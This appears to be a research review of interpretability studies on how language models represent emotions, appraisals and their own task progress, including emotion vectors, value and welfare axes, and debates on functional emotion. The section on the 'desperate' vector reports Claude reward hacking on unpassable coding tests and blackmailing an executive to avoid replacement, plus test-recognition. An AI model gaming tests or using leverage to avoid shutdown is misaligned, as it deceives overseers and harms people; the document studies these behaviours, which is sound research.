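The vector for the assistant's anger on the assistant's turns closely resembled the vector for the user's anger on the user's turns. The two other-speaker vectors also resembled each other, but present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. If the model had a fixed vector for "the assistant is angry", the two vectors in the bottom row would be similar. The representation works more like the words "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is talking.

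Each set arranged the emotions in much the same way, but along different directions. The earlier vectors, extracted from stories, were closer to the present-speaker set. When the researchers applied the story vectors and the present-speaker vectors to new prompts, the activations of one set accounted on average for 66% of the variation in the other.

The pattern also held when Sofroniew and colleagues replaced the user and assistant labels with "Person 1" and "Person 2". They presented these dialogues both as plain transcripts and as stories told by the assistant, and both versions gave very similar vectors. They conclude that the model uses the same representations for any pair of speakers, although they cannot rule out an assistant-specific representation that their method missed.

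This reuse makes sense if models learn to represent characters' emotions before they learn to play an assistant. Hollowell found the arrangement of the story-based vectors in a version of Gemma 2 27B that had no assistant training. But neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues repeated the speaker experiments, so the evidence for separate present-speaker and other-speaker vectors comes from one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the dialogues.

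### What the other-speaker vectors contain

Sofroniew and colleagues used each set of vectors to steer the assistant's reply to "Hi, Claude." Adding the present-speaker vector for "afraid" produced a plea for help, while the other-speaker vector produced reassurance, beginning "Hello. You're safe." Adding the other-speaker vector for "angry" produced an apology. The effect was less clear with the other-speaker vector for "surprised", which led the assistant to welcome the user to a luxury car dealership.

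The other-speaker vectors seem to include some information about how to respond. The one for "angry" was most similar to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry", "guilty" and "docile", with cosines of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.33. But a cosine of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of a vector's squared length, so most of the vector for another speaker's anger is not shared with the vector for "sorry".

More broadly, agitated emotions in one speaker tended to correspond to calmer ones in the other. The correlation was −0.47 for arousal but only 0.07 for valence. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that the dialogues could have created some of these links, because the model that wrote them may have portrayed natural pairs of emotions more convincingly than unnatural ones.

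Appraisal theory would predict the link between another person's anger and one's own guilt if both people agree on who is to blame. The researchers measured only emotion vectors, so the experiment does not show that a judgement of blame connects the two emotions. The model may instead have learned directly that people apologise to someone who is angry.

### The emotion that matters at each token

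An emotion vector stops being active before a character would plausibly stop feeling the emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as one from a user who had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency. Activations at the end of the messages had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon just before the assistant's reply, and the "loving" vector was more active at the colon in every case.

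The activations at the colon predicted the emotional content of the next 20 tokens with a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the user's message. These two correlations are only just mathematically compatible with the correlation between the two sets of activations, so the researchers may not have calculated all three from the same measurements. The results still suggest that the activations shift from representing the user's emotion to representing the one the assistant's reply is about to convey.

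The vectors also represent the emotions of people who are not speaking. In 16 scenarios, the text described two people with different emotions and then referred back to each. When a word such as "her" referred to the calm person, the "calm" vector was weak in the early layers and stronger in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low. The model had apparently retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text.

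For every token, each attention layer stores a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to find the earlier token and retrieve information from its value. At "her", the model can therefore recover the woman's emotion through attention, even if no "calm" vector was active on the words in between. By contrast, a person who has had terrible news usually stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

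Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues that each began with a description of one character's emotion, then trained a classifier to identify that emotion from activations during the character's turns. There were 15 emotions, so random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the character does | Accuracy on held-out dialogues |
|---|---|
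| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it | 76.0% |
| Discusses a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Talks about other people | 82.6% |

The neutral topics are probably the best test, because they give the fewest clues to how the character feels. Accuracy was lowest there, though still well above chance. But the classifier's directions responded weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated them most had little emotional content, so the classifier had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that any lasting state is either encoded in a way that a linear probe cannot read, or implicit in the stored keys and values.

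A related search for hidden emotions produced an "anger" vector that was active when characters said they were not angry in situations where they might well be. Steering with such vectors usually made characters deny an emotion, so the researchers interpret the vectors as representing deflection rather than a persistent hidden emotion.

### An appraisal needs a value and an owner

The statement "this person lacks control" contains a value, low control, and an owner, the person it applies to. Suppose the neighbour is standing by the gate and could grab the dog, while the narrator is watching from an upstairs window. Control is high for the neighbour and low for the narrator. To answer questions about both people, a model has to associate each value with the right person.

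The agency value depends on whose emotion it describes. If the neighbour opened the gate, the event is other-agency for the narrator but self-agency for the neighbour. Crowd-enVENT has ratings only for the narrator, so Tak and colleagues' probes did not need to make this distinction. A probe that detects "the narrator did not cause this" would help identify the narrator's emotion but would be misleading about the neighbour's.

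Steering shows that an activation's value along an emotion vector is not enough to identify whose emotion it describes. Sofroniew and colleagues added the story-based emotion vectors to the beginning of an answer about an unspecified man, "He feels", and to one about the assistant, "I feel". Each vector made its own emotion word more likely in both cases, so whose emotion it was depended on the sentence, not the vector.

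In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied how models keep track of simpler facts, such as which colour belongs to which shape. They found that when a text describes a green square and a blue circle, for example, models mark each pair with its own two vectors, one attached to the shape and the other to its colour. Models use these binding vectors like matching labels to connect each shape with its colour. Every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families used them.

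*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) identified a part of the activations that mainly encodes the order in which things appear and is crucial to binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used sentences such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and found that models gather information about each group at its last member, here "jam" and "pie".

No published study appears to have tested whether models bind appraisals to people in this way. The 16 scenarios with two people come closest, but they stated the emotions, and the researchers did not change the links between emotions and people. Yu and colleagues' probes distinguished between people in the same vignette, such as the platoon leader and the soldier, but each question named the person it was about. The result shows that a model can compute a value for a named person, but it doesn't show how the model stores the values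 for everyone in the story.

Researchers could give a model the sentence "Anna was holding the dog's lead, and Ben was watching from upstairs," swap the binding vectors of the two names, and ask who could have stopped the dog. If the answer changed from Anna to Ben while the model still represented one person as having control and the other as lacking it, the swap would have changed which person each control value was assigned to without changing the values themselves.

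### A mark on the assistant's messages

A model may also encode who wrote a passage separately from any emotion in it. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed identical, emotionally neutral texts in assistant, user and system messages. In 13 of 25 models, the activations for the assistant version were distinct from those for the other two. The researchers call this difference a self-index.

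Seven of the 13 models could also recognise the assistant's messages when asked who had written them, but none of the 12 without the mark could. For example, Qwen3.8-27B gave the answer "you" a probability of 0.77 for the assistant's messages and at most 0.07 for the others.

The researchers then edited the mark in six models. When they gave an assistant message the values that the same text had as a user message, along eight directions per layer, the rate of "you" answers fell to at most 0.07. The reverse edit made the models more likely to attribute a user's message to themselves, though the size of the effect varied widely. Edits along random directions changed the answers much less.

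The mark concerns the assistant's role, whether or not the model wrote the text. It can depend heavily on formatting. When the researchers removed an empty reasoning section that the standard format adds to Qwen3.8-27B's earlier messages, the model's probability of answering "you" without reasoning fell from 0.79 to 0.10. They did not test emotional texts, so it is unknown whether models combine this mark with an emotion or appraisal. Even if they do, the combination would not be enough to identify whose emotion it is, because an assistant can write about somebody else's fear.

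### When one model copy claims another's assignment

In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) studied ownership of goals rather than emotions by linking two copies of the same model through their stored keys and values (the key–value cache). Each copy read a private card about choosing a delivery service. The priority might be fastest delivery for one copy, the partner, and highest reliability for the other, the receiver. Both cards named the two participants and gave the priority of a bystander called Robin, but only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for packages sent on Thursdays.

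While the receiver reflected on its choice and answered questions, its attention also read the partner's cache:

o = o_own + β(o_partner − o_own)

Here o_own is what an attention unit would retrieve from the receiver's cache alone, o_partner is what it would retrieve from the partner's cache alone, and β is the share of attention that goes to the partner's cache. The receiver gave the correct surcharge in every answer, so the partner's information had reached it. But when Xu asked the receiver which priority it had received at the start, it often named the partner's priority.

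The table shows how often this happened. A cache can occupy the same token positions as the receiver's own text or the positions just before it. Double weight makes the partner's cache count twice as much. In the last two rows, the partner sent a short written reflection instead of its cache.

| What the receiver could read | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own card | 0% | 0% |
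| Partner's cache, same positions | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Same positions, double weight | 95.8% | 85.1% |
| Partner's cache, placed in front | 5.0% | 43.4% |
| Placed in front, double weight | 36.3% | 72.4% |
| Message signed by the partner | 0% | 0% |
| Unsigned message | 14.6% | 0% |

If ownership made no difference, we would expect an error rate of about half, because each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner. When the two copies swapped priorities, the priority that had won before usually won again. The partner's name was in the cache, but even rewriting the partner's card in the third person barely reduced the errors. At equal weight, Qwen made the error in 47.8% of answers with the rewritten card, compared with 52.3% with the ordinary card in the same tests.

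The receiver also mixed up information about Robin. When the two cards gave Robin different priorities, the receiver chose the version on the partner's card about half the time. With the caches at the same positions, it failed to keep the two sources apart, and one result was that it mistook the partner's assignment for its own.

Placing the partner's cache in front reduced the error sharply in Qwen but did not help either model tell its own priority from the partner's. When Xu asked which priority the partner had, correct answers fell from 17.3% to 12.8% in Qwen and from 41.0% to 31.5% in Llama. Llama also gave inconsistent answers about itself. It named the partner's priority as its current priority in only 5.8% of answers, but as its original assignment in 43.4%.

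The receiver also could not reliably report the problem. At double weight, with the caches at the same positions, 96.1% of Qwen's answers stated that another participant's memory had been inserted, but so did 93.9% when the inserted cache was a copy of Qwen's own.

The error arose mainly when the receiver retrieved information to answer a question. In Qwen at double weight, disconnecting the partner's cache after the reflection but before the questions reduced the error from 97.1% to 1.3%. This fits the finding that models retrieve a person's emotion when it is needed, and suggests that they may also have to determine at that point whose emotion it is.

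Xu's results show that a model can use information from a cache without keeping track of its owner, even when the cache contains the owner's name. They do not show that a chatbot will mistake a user's fear for the assistant's, because ordinary conversations do not place two texts at the same positions and these models can keep track of ownership in normal text. With a signed message, Qwen correctly attributed the partner's priority in 95.2% of answers and Llama in 86.6%.

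Xu tested only two small models and did not examine their internal representations, so the role of binding vectors is unknown. A self-index might not have helped, because both copies had read their cards as the same kind of participant. To extend the experiment to appraisals, researchers could let only one participant cancel the order, then ask each copy who could still prevent a late delivery. They could also train a probe for control to see whether the receiver's activations represent the partner's lack of control as the receiver's own.

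## Activations that track how the model's own task is going

To look for a model's representation of its own situation, researchers need a task that can go well or badly for the model. Three studies from 2026 used such tasks: a maze, a guessing game, and programming problems with no honest solution.

### A maze with meaningless rewards

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied how reinforcement learning changes a model's activations. This training adjusts the model's weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Most training tasks have emotional associations that could confuse the results, so they built a grid maze out of emoji that have none. Moving onto a ruler earned a reward, and moving onto a card index brought a penalty. Receipts marked the ordinary path, where each step brought a very small penalty.

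The main model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, saw only its position and the four neighbouring tiles, and answered with N, E, S or W. After training, the researchers took its activations at the token where it chose a move and calculated two vectors:

v_reward = a_reward − (a_punish + a_path) / 2

v_punish = a_punish − (a_reward + a_path) / 2

Here a_reward, a_punish and a_path are the average activations for runs that ended on each kind of tile. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. The formulas produce part of this result, because the cosine would be −0.5 if the three averages were equally far apart. But the vectors were still nearly opposite when the researchers compared rewarded and punished moves with ordinary path moves alone, where equal distances would give a cosine of +0.5. The opposition is therefore probably not just a product of the formulas.

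Han and colleagues then added the vectors to the model's activations in tasks unrelated to the maze.

| Measure | Adding the punishment vector | Adding the reward vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about the model's state and the maze emoji | More negative | More positive |
| Reasoning about maths problems | Loops of self-doubt and correction | Less backtracking |
| Probability of answering "True" when asked if its answer is correct | Lower | Higher |
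| Response to requests | More refusals | More compliance |

The vectors from the trained model had the same effects in models that had not been trained on the maze. Similar effects appeared in models trained only to predict text. The researchers conclude that maze training used an existing direction rather than creating a new one. They call this direction a functional welfare axis because it seems to track whether the model is succeeding or failing at its task. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

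In their most important control, the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward. The effects followed the reward, so they did not come from the model's existing associations with rulers. The results also held across model sizes, model families and reinforcement learning algorithms, and with both partial and full retraining of the weights. They largely persisted when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example outputs, so the axis does not seem to depend on reward itself.

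The welfare axis is also mostly distinct from the valence axis of emotion vectors. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that their cosine similarity is only 0.12, so about 1.4% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. After maze training, the reward vector fell on the pleasant side of the valence axis and the punishment vector on the unpleasant side, a pattern that was absent before training. The low cosine makes it unlikely that the two axes are the same, though activations along them could still rise and fall together.

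### Being on the right track

In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the reward a system can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in Qwen3-8B, an estimate of how likely the model's current approach is to achieve its goal.

They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 conversations in which an assistant plays a guessing game. The assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user answers each attempt with +1 or −1. At some point the assistant works out the rule, and from then on it succeeds at the first attempt. The researchers ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and used the first paragraph after this discovery:

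v = average over conversations of (h_after − h_before)

One example paragraph is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." h_after is the average activation on the words after the dash, and h_before is the average on the words before it. The result, v, is the value axis. At layers 21 and 22, it distinguished "before" from "after" for 25 new rules with an AUROC above 0.95.

Position alone could partly explain that score, because the "after" words always come later in the paragraph, for new rules as well as old ones. The contrast also doesn't quite match the definition of value. The assistant already knows the rule when it starts the paragraph, so it is likely to succeed both before and after it writes the dash. The axis may therefore represent having met a requirement more than having good prospects. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their construction could have captured features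 peculiar to the game.

The stronger evidence comes from other tasks. Qwen3-8B attempted 455 questions from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and the researchers then asked it whether its answer was correct. Activations along the value axis just before the reply separated the questions on which it usually said "yes" from the others, with an AUROC above 0.75. The model also generated ten solutions to each question. The 1,584 solutions that contained a phrase such as "Wait" or "Actually" had lower values on average than the other 2,966, and the value dropped sharply just before the model changed course.

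Steering towards high value made the model more likely to say that a partial solution would be correct, and less likely to backtrack. It also produced shorter programs with fewer comments. Steering towards low value did the reverse, and filled some programs with rambling comments about the thought process. When the researchers asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, high-value steering made "yes" less likely, so steering doesn't simply make the model agree.

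### The "desperate" vector on failing tasks

Sofroniew and colleagues took vectors they had already extracted from stories and applied them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it worked. Some of the tasks were programming problems whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but on the largest list, Python's built-in function took about five times longer than the time limit. The numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, so a formula could give the total almost instantly. One of the model's solutions checked only ten numbers for even spacing before applying the formula, so it would give wrong totals for many other lists. Passing the tests this way without doing the task is called reward hacking.

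In a transcript where the model cheated, the "desperate" vector was weak while the model read the problem. It strengthened after the first failed test and with each further failure, and was especially active as the model considered a shortcut. It fell when the tests passed, rose a little as the model rechecked its solution, then fell again. In a long programming session, the same vector became active when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do, while the "happy" vector weakened.

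These are individual transcripts, and the programming session came from a search for strong activations, so they cannot show how regularly the vector tracks failure. The steering experiments are more systematic, and the table gives their rates of reward hacking and blackmail. Steering strength is relative to the typical length of a hidden state. In the blackmail scenario, the assistant learns from company emails that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair.

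| Behaviour and steering strength | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking, seven tasks, 0.1 | | About 70% | About 5% | About 10% | About 65% |
| Reward hacking, list task, 0.05 | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Blackmail, 0.05 | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

The blackmail results come from an earlier version of the model, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. Without steering, the "desperate" vector was also more active in those of the scenario's six variants that led to more blackmail.

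In the list task, steering towards "desperate" led to cheating without any obvious emotion in the text, so the vector changes more than the tone of the writing. It may still represent what desperate characters typically do in stories, such as breaking rules. Sofroniew and colleagues did not test whether the vector leads to cheating by changing the model's assessment of its task.

### Correctness and confidence

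The first two axes may simply track whether an answer is correct or how confident the model is in it. Han and colleagues found that the welfare axis distinguishes correct from incorrect answers to maths and general-knowledge questions, even among answers in which the model was about equally confident. They conclude that the axis tracks more than confidence.

Williams points out that on the maths problems, the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and measured the axis immediately afterwards, so the model could know the result without having assessed its own work. If the comparison at equal confidence used the same measurement, it shows that the axis responds to news of success or failure. That would count against the confidence interpretation, but the axis might also be responding to the words "right" and "wrong" in any context.

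Jiang and colleagues tested correctness by inserting correct and corrupted programs into the assistant's reply. Across 225 problems, correct programs had higher values on average than all four kinds of corrupted program. The gap was 1.05 standard deviations when the researchers shuffled the lines, 0.69 when they replaced the variable names with single letters, and smaller for programs with logical bugs or syntax errors.

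Renaming variables makes a program harder to read but does not change what it does. The value axis responds to renaming, so it cannot be tracking correctness alone. This also casts some doubt on the claim that the axis estimates success, because the renamed program would pass the same tests. The axis may partly measure how orderly or familiar the text looks.

Confidence is harder to rule out, and Jiang and colleagues themselves describe the axis as tracking confidence in the task. They argue that this confidence is broader than the model's certainty about its next word, which does not indicate whether the whole approach will succeed. They also trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "accordion", from a list. After training, that word had the highest value in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. When the researchers asked 20 of these models to use their preferred word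 in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did under high-value steering. None of these words would make a program more correct, so the axis seems to reflect goals acquired in training as well as the chance of a right answer.

Expecting to succeed is also different from being certain. A model that gives itself a 95% chance of success is as certain of the outcome as one that gives itself a 5% chance, and both are more certain than one that gives itself 50%. Activations at 5% and 95% should therefore have similar values along a direction for certainty but opposite values along a direction for expected success. Jiang and colleagues divided the model's answers at 50%, so they grouped cases where it was sure it had failed with cases where it was undecided. The impossible programming tasks would allow a better comparison, between a model that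 is still unsure whether a solution exists and one that has worked out that none does.

### Whose success?

The best evidence that any of these directions concerns the assistant's own progress comes from the same word-preference experiment. In ten of the trained models, Jiang and colleagues compared the preferred word in the user's list with the same word in the assistant's reply. The share of trials in which the preferred word had the highest value rose from 24.1% to 35.9% in the reply, but only from 19.3% to 20.2% in the user's list.

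Jiang and colleagues derived a second direction, the "boundary" axis, by comparing the paragraph in which the assistant first satisfied the hidden rule with the next one, written after the user had answered +1. Activations along this axis increased for the preferred word in both places. Steering a word in the user's list along the boundary axis also made an untrained model choose it more often, raising the rate from 37.7% to 44.1%, while steering along the value axis did not. They conclude that the boundary axis represents how good something is, and that the value axis represents how confident the assistant is in the course it has taken.

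This shows that the value axis depends on who is speaking, but not that it tracks only the model's own success. A further test could have the assistant tell a story about a student who is getting an equation wrong. If the value falls as the student makes mistakes, the axis tracks the success of whatever the current text describes. Williams suggests a similar test for the welfare axis, in which the model watches others attempt a task. Apparently nobody has run either test.

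The "desperate" vector also activates for people other than the assistant. In the blackmail scenario, its activation rose sharply on an email in which the executive begs a colleague to keep the affair private. In the programming tasks, no other person is in trouble, so it is more plausible that the vector represents the assistant's situation there.

### Going badly, beyond repair or self-inflicted

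All three directions respond to something like goal congruence. The table shows how they relate to the other appraisals.

| Appraisal | Functional welfare axis | Value axis | "Desperate" vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal congruence | Separates rewarded from punished moves | Higher once a requirement is met, lower for corrupted programs | Rises after failed tests and falls when they pass |
| Certainty | Steering changes stated confidence | Tracks and changes stated confidence | Not measured |
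| Controllability | Not varied separately | Not varied separately | Rises as time, tokens or honest options run out |
| Agency | Not varied, since the model chose every move | Not varied, since the text was always the assistant's | Not varied |

Each study confounds the task going badly with the model being unable to fix it. In the maze, tiles became punished after the model had visited them. A well-trained model probably stepped onto a punished tile mostly when no better neighbouring tile was left, sometimes because it had already visited the better ones. In such runs, a bad outcome, a lack of options and the model's own responsibility would occur together, and the punishment vector would combine them.

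The effects of the punishment vector are mixed in the same way. Backtracking makes sense if the current attempt is failing but another might work, while refusing makes more sense if there is no point in trying. The vector also makes words for failure and impossibility more likely. If the researchers had compared punished moves the model could have avoided with ones it could not, they might have found separate directions for the two.

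Low activation along the value axis resembles a judgement that the current approach is failing and that a different one is worth trying. But activation also varies before the assistant starts responding. Jiang and colleagues measured it at the end of more than 57,000 prompts people had sent to chatbots. Among the quarter of prompts with the highest values, 33% asked the model to extract information from a supplied text, compared with none in the lowest quarter. Open-ended and politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, tended to have low values. The version of the model without assistant training did not show these trends. Nothing has gone wrong before the response begins, so these differences resemble a judgement of coping potential more than one of goal congruence.

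Desperation seems the most likely of the three to involve control, because people feel desperate when ordinary remedies have run out. The blackmail results give this some support, because steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced the rate of blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion is not enough to produce it. In appraisal theory, sadness goes with having little power to change what has happened, which gives no reason to act. Desperation may combine a threat with the belief that a drastic way out remains. But this is an interpretation of emotion vectors, and Sofroniew and colleagues did not measure what the model represented about its options.

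*desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* argues that the welfare axis combines registering a failure with reacting badly to it. Steering a failing model towards the reward end might calm it only by making it worse at noticing that it is failing. The post proposes training a model on invented documents that describe setbacks as normal and useful, then adding the punishment vector. If the model refused and doubted itself less than an untreated model but still detected its errors, reacting badly to a failure would be separable from registering it.

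None of the studies varies who caused the problem. Even in the corrupted programs, where the researchers introduced the bugs, the faulty code appeared as the assistant's own work. An experiment on a coding assistant could vary the cause and the possibility of repair independently, while keeping the final error message the same:

| | The assistant can repair it | The assistant cannot repair it |
|---|---|---|
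| The assistant caused it | It deleted a file that has a backup | It deleted the only copy |
| The user caused it | The user deleted a file that has a backup | The user deleted the only copy |

If the value or welfare axis represents only goal congruence, it should respond about equally to the missing file in all four cases. Losing a file that has a backup is also a smaller setback, so the researchers would need some repairable cases in which the model loses as much time or work as it does in the permanent ones. A direction for controllability should still separate the columns after this adjustment, and a direction for agency should separate the rows. The researchers could also check whether the "guilty" vector is stronger in the top row, as it should be if the model associates responsibility for its own failures with guilt.

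## Arguments over whether a model appraises its own situation

The case for saying that a language model appraises its own situation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model represents appraisal variables, such as control and responsibility.
2. Some of its representations track its own progress.
3. These representations change its behaviour in the way appraisals change a person's.
4. The model therefore appraises its own situation, in a functional sense.

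The evidence doesn't quite show that models appraise their own situation on dimensions such as control and responsibility. The evidence that they represent these dimensions comes from texts about people, while the evidence about their own tasks mostly concerns whether things are going well or badly. A model could have general knowledge of how people judge events and a separate estimate of its own progress. That estimate would be an appraisal on at most one dimension, goal congruence, which would not explain why one person tries again after a failure and another gives up.

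Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on the model's representations of emotion concepts. They do not claim that the model feels anything, and they note that it has no body and no single first-person perspective. But they reject the idea that the vectors are "just" part of simulating a character. They argue that the model does its work by playing the assistant, so whatever drives the character also drives the model's behaviour.

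That is a good reason to study the vectors, but the definition is too weak for appraisal. If researchers added the "desperate" vector while the model did an easy sum, the model might behave desperately even though nothing in the task called for it. To count as an appraisal, a state would also have to arise from how the task affects the model's goals.

### Appraising, or knowing about appraisals?

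Goldenberg and Gross doubt that the emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 work as human appraisals do. They expect emotions to vary with context because appraisals depend on a person's concerns. They also cite a meta-analysis by Lindquist and colleagues of brain-imaging studies, which found that no emotion consistently activated its own brain region. If human fear varies this much between occasions, they argue, a single consistent fear vector looks more like knowledge of the concept than like being afraid.

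The consistency may partly reflect the method, since averaging over stories removes the differences between them. Also, not every appraisal theory predicts that fear itself varies. Smith and Lazarus argue that the appraisal varies with a person's concerns, so the important question is whether the same event produces different activations when the model has different goals.

Some evidence suggests that models appraise their own situation. In the maze experiment, the effects followed the reward when the researchers swapped the emoji. Jiang and colleagues also trained some models to prefer a particular word, then placed each model's preferred word in 20 ordinary sentences and measured how much training had raised its value. The rise was about 25 times as large as for the other 49 words in the study. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs with more comments when they had to use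 it in their code, the opposite of what happened with preferred words. How a model responded to a word like "accordion" therefore depended on the preferences it had learned.

Those goals came from training. A stricter test would change the goal in the prompt and keep the event the same. The message "3 tests failed" is bad news for an assistant that has to make a program pass its tests, but good news for one that has to write tests exposing a known bug. If the message moved activations in opposite directions along the value axis in these two cases, the model would be judging it by the goal in the prompt.

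Zare (2026) raises a version of the objection in *Functional Emotion Without Character*. Human writing already relates fear, anger and shame to one another, so a model could inherit those relations by learning to predict text, without having any emotions of its own. Steering can't rule this out, because adding a fear vector would still change the output of a model that only uses the meaning of fear to predict what comes next. Zare asks instead for structure that tracks the system's own history of operation and that human emotion concepts can't fully explain. The welfare axis is a candidate, since it responded to emoji with no emotional associations. But the axis already existed in models that had only learned to predict text, so it may come from human writing too.

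Zare also assesses emotion vectors by four conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed for beliefs: accuracy, coherence, generality across subjects, and use by the model. Steering provides good evidence of use, but accuracy has no clear equivalent for emotions, which can be fitting or unfitting but not true or false. Accuracy is easier to assess for appraisals. For example, a model either can or can't repair a program, so researchers can check whether its judgement of control is correct.

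### Whose progress?

Even if a model judges events by a goal, the judgement may not be its own. Williams raises this objection about pleasant and unpleasant states and calls the missing property "mineness". A person whose girlfriend says they are in a bad mood can conclude that she must be right, but that conclusion is different from the mood itself. Since Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses the same emotion vectors for whoever is speaking, Williams thinks the vectors may be closer to beliefs about characters, one of whom is the assistant.

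Williams also argues, in reply, that people probably use some of the same machinery for their own emotions and for other people's, so shared vectors don't rule out that a state is the model's own. Some other mechanism might make it so, such as a later part of the network that uses the vector differently when it concerns the assistant. But nobody has identified such a mechanism, and shared vectors are what we would expect if the model only had beliefs about characters.

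Williams discounts the fact that a vector for the assistant's own emotion makes the model act the emotion out, because an actor does this too. A model might play a role only for a while, as when a user asks it to be a pirate, or it might always be playing the assistant, a character it learned in training. Sofroniew and colleagues found the same vectors active when the assistant expressed sadness in its normal voice and when a user asked it to play a sad character. This is some evidence that the unprompted emotion is no more real than the requested one.

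Williams suggests testing the idea that the assistant is a permanent role by steering the model towards other characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent. If a supposed sign of pleasure in abstract debate grew stronger in the philosopher and weaker in the estate agent, it would probably belong to the role. Some philosophers reply that the roles themselves could have mental states. If so, the argument's conclusion needs only a small change, because the assistant character, rather than the network that produces it, would be appraising its situation.

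Another question is whether success matters to the model at all. Zare argues that an emotion needs stakes, meaning internal conditions that affect whether the system can keep operating and that change how it acts. A robot with an empty battery stops working, whereas a model can ignore a sentence saying that its battery is low, and a later sentence can contradict it. Zare suggests comparing an agent under an enforced limit, such as a quota of tool calls that runs out, with one that only reads about such a limit, to see whether the real limit changes the agent's planning in a way that the described one does not.

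This test is limited because a language model's activations depend on its weights and the tokens it has processed. A real quota and a fictitious one will produce the same activations unless the real one changes the text, for example by making a tool call fail. The rise in the "desperate" vector as Claude used up its tokens therefore can't show whether the limit itself mattered. Zare's condition may also be stricter than appraisal requires. An exam is relevant to a student who wants to pass it, even if the result doesn't affect the student's ability to function.

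### Does the model behave as if it had appraised?

Goldenberg and Gross hold that an emotion reorganises how a person processes information. Fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last for a whole episode. They argue that Claude's vectors influence its output only as any other feature of the context would, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure.

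A model's processing can vary even though its structure is fixed. How strongly it attends to each earlier token depends on its hidden states, and a model that reasons in writing can spend more or less time on a problem. Steering Qwen3-8B towards low value made it backtrack more, which changed how much work it did before answering. Steering Claude towards anger also affected its planning in the blackmail scenario. Blackmail was most frequent at a steering strength of about 0.025, but at 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

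These changes don't meet Goldenberg and Gross's criterion, which is a sustained change in attention, speed and type of response. The criterion doesn't require a body. Their example is a threatened group whose members all focus on the threat and decide faster. Researchers could measure whether a failed test makes a language model attend more to error messages, and for how many tokens the change lasts.

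Williams looks for a different effect on behaviour, which is that pleasant states lead us to seek more of something and unpleasant ones lead us to seek less. In *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Ren and colleagues gave models a function that ended the conversation. Models used it more in the kinds of conversation that they tended to say made them less happy, although the link was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model might have learned which topics are inappropriate, which would explain both the reports and the exits.

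Sofroniew and colleagues tested this more directly by asking Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector to the model's activations on an activity's description raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 means that an activity previously chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time. But because the steering was applied to the description, it may have changed how the model represented the activity instead of how it evaluated it.

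Moods also affect how people interpret ambiguous events. Williams cites research by Lerner and Keltner in which fearful people made pessimistic judgements and angry people made optimistic ones. Both emotions are unpleasant, so pleasantness alone does not predict this difference, but an appraisal theorist can explain it by the greater certainty and control in anger. Researchers could steer a coding assistant towards each emotion and show it an ambiguous message, such as "the reviewer wants to talk about your changes". If the model predicted a rejection when steered towards fear and predicted that it would win the argument when steered towards anger, pleasantness could not explain the difference. Williams cautions that in any test of this kind, the model might still be imitating descriptions of frightened and angry people in its training data.

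### From appraisal to feeling

Williams argues that a model could estimate its own progress and act on the estimate without being in a pleasant or unpleasant state. A calm chess player can follow how a game is going without much pleasure or displeasure, and people often become more anxious as they get closer to a goal. A smell can also please us when we have no relevant goal.

This objection blocks the inference from appraisal to feeling, but it doesn't count against the claim that a model appraises its own situation. Williams allows that judging one's progress may be one of the triggers of pleasant and unpleasant states, and many appraisal theorists give such judgements this role. Smith and Lazarus, however, would not count a progress estimate as an appraisal if nothing were at stake. They would call the chess player's judgement cold knowledge if the player had no stake in winning, and would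 expect an emotion if the player did care.

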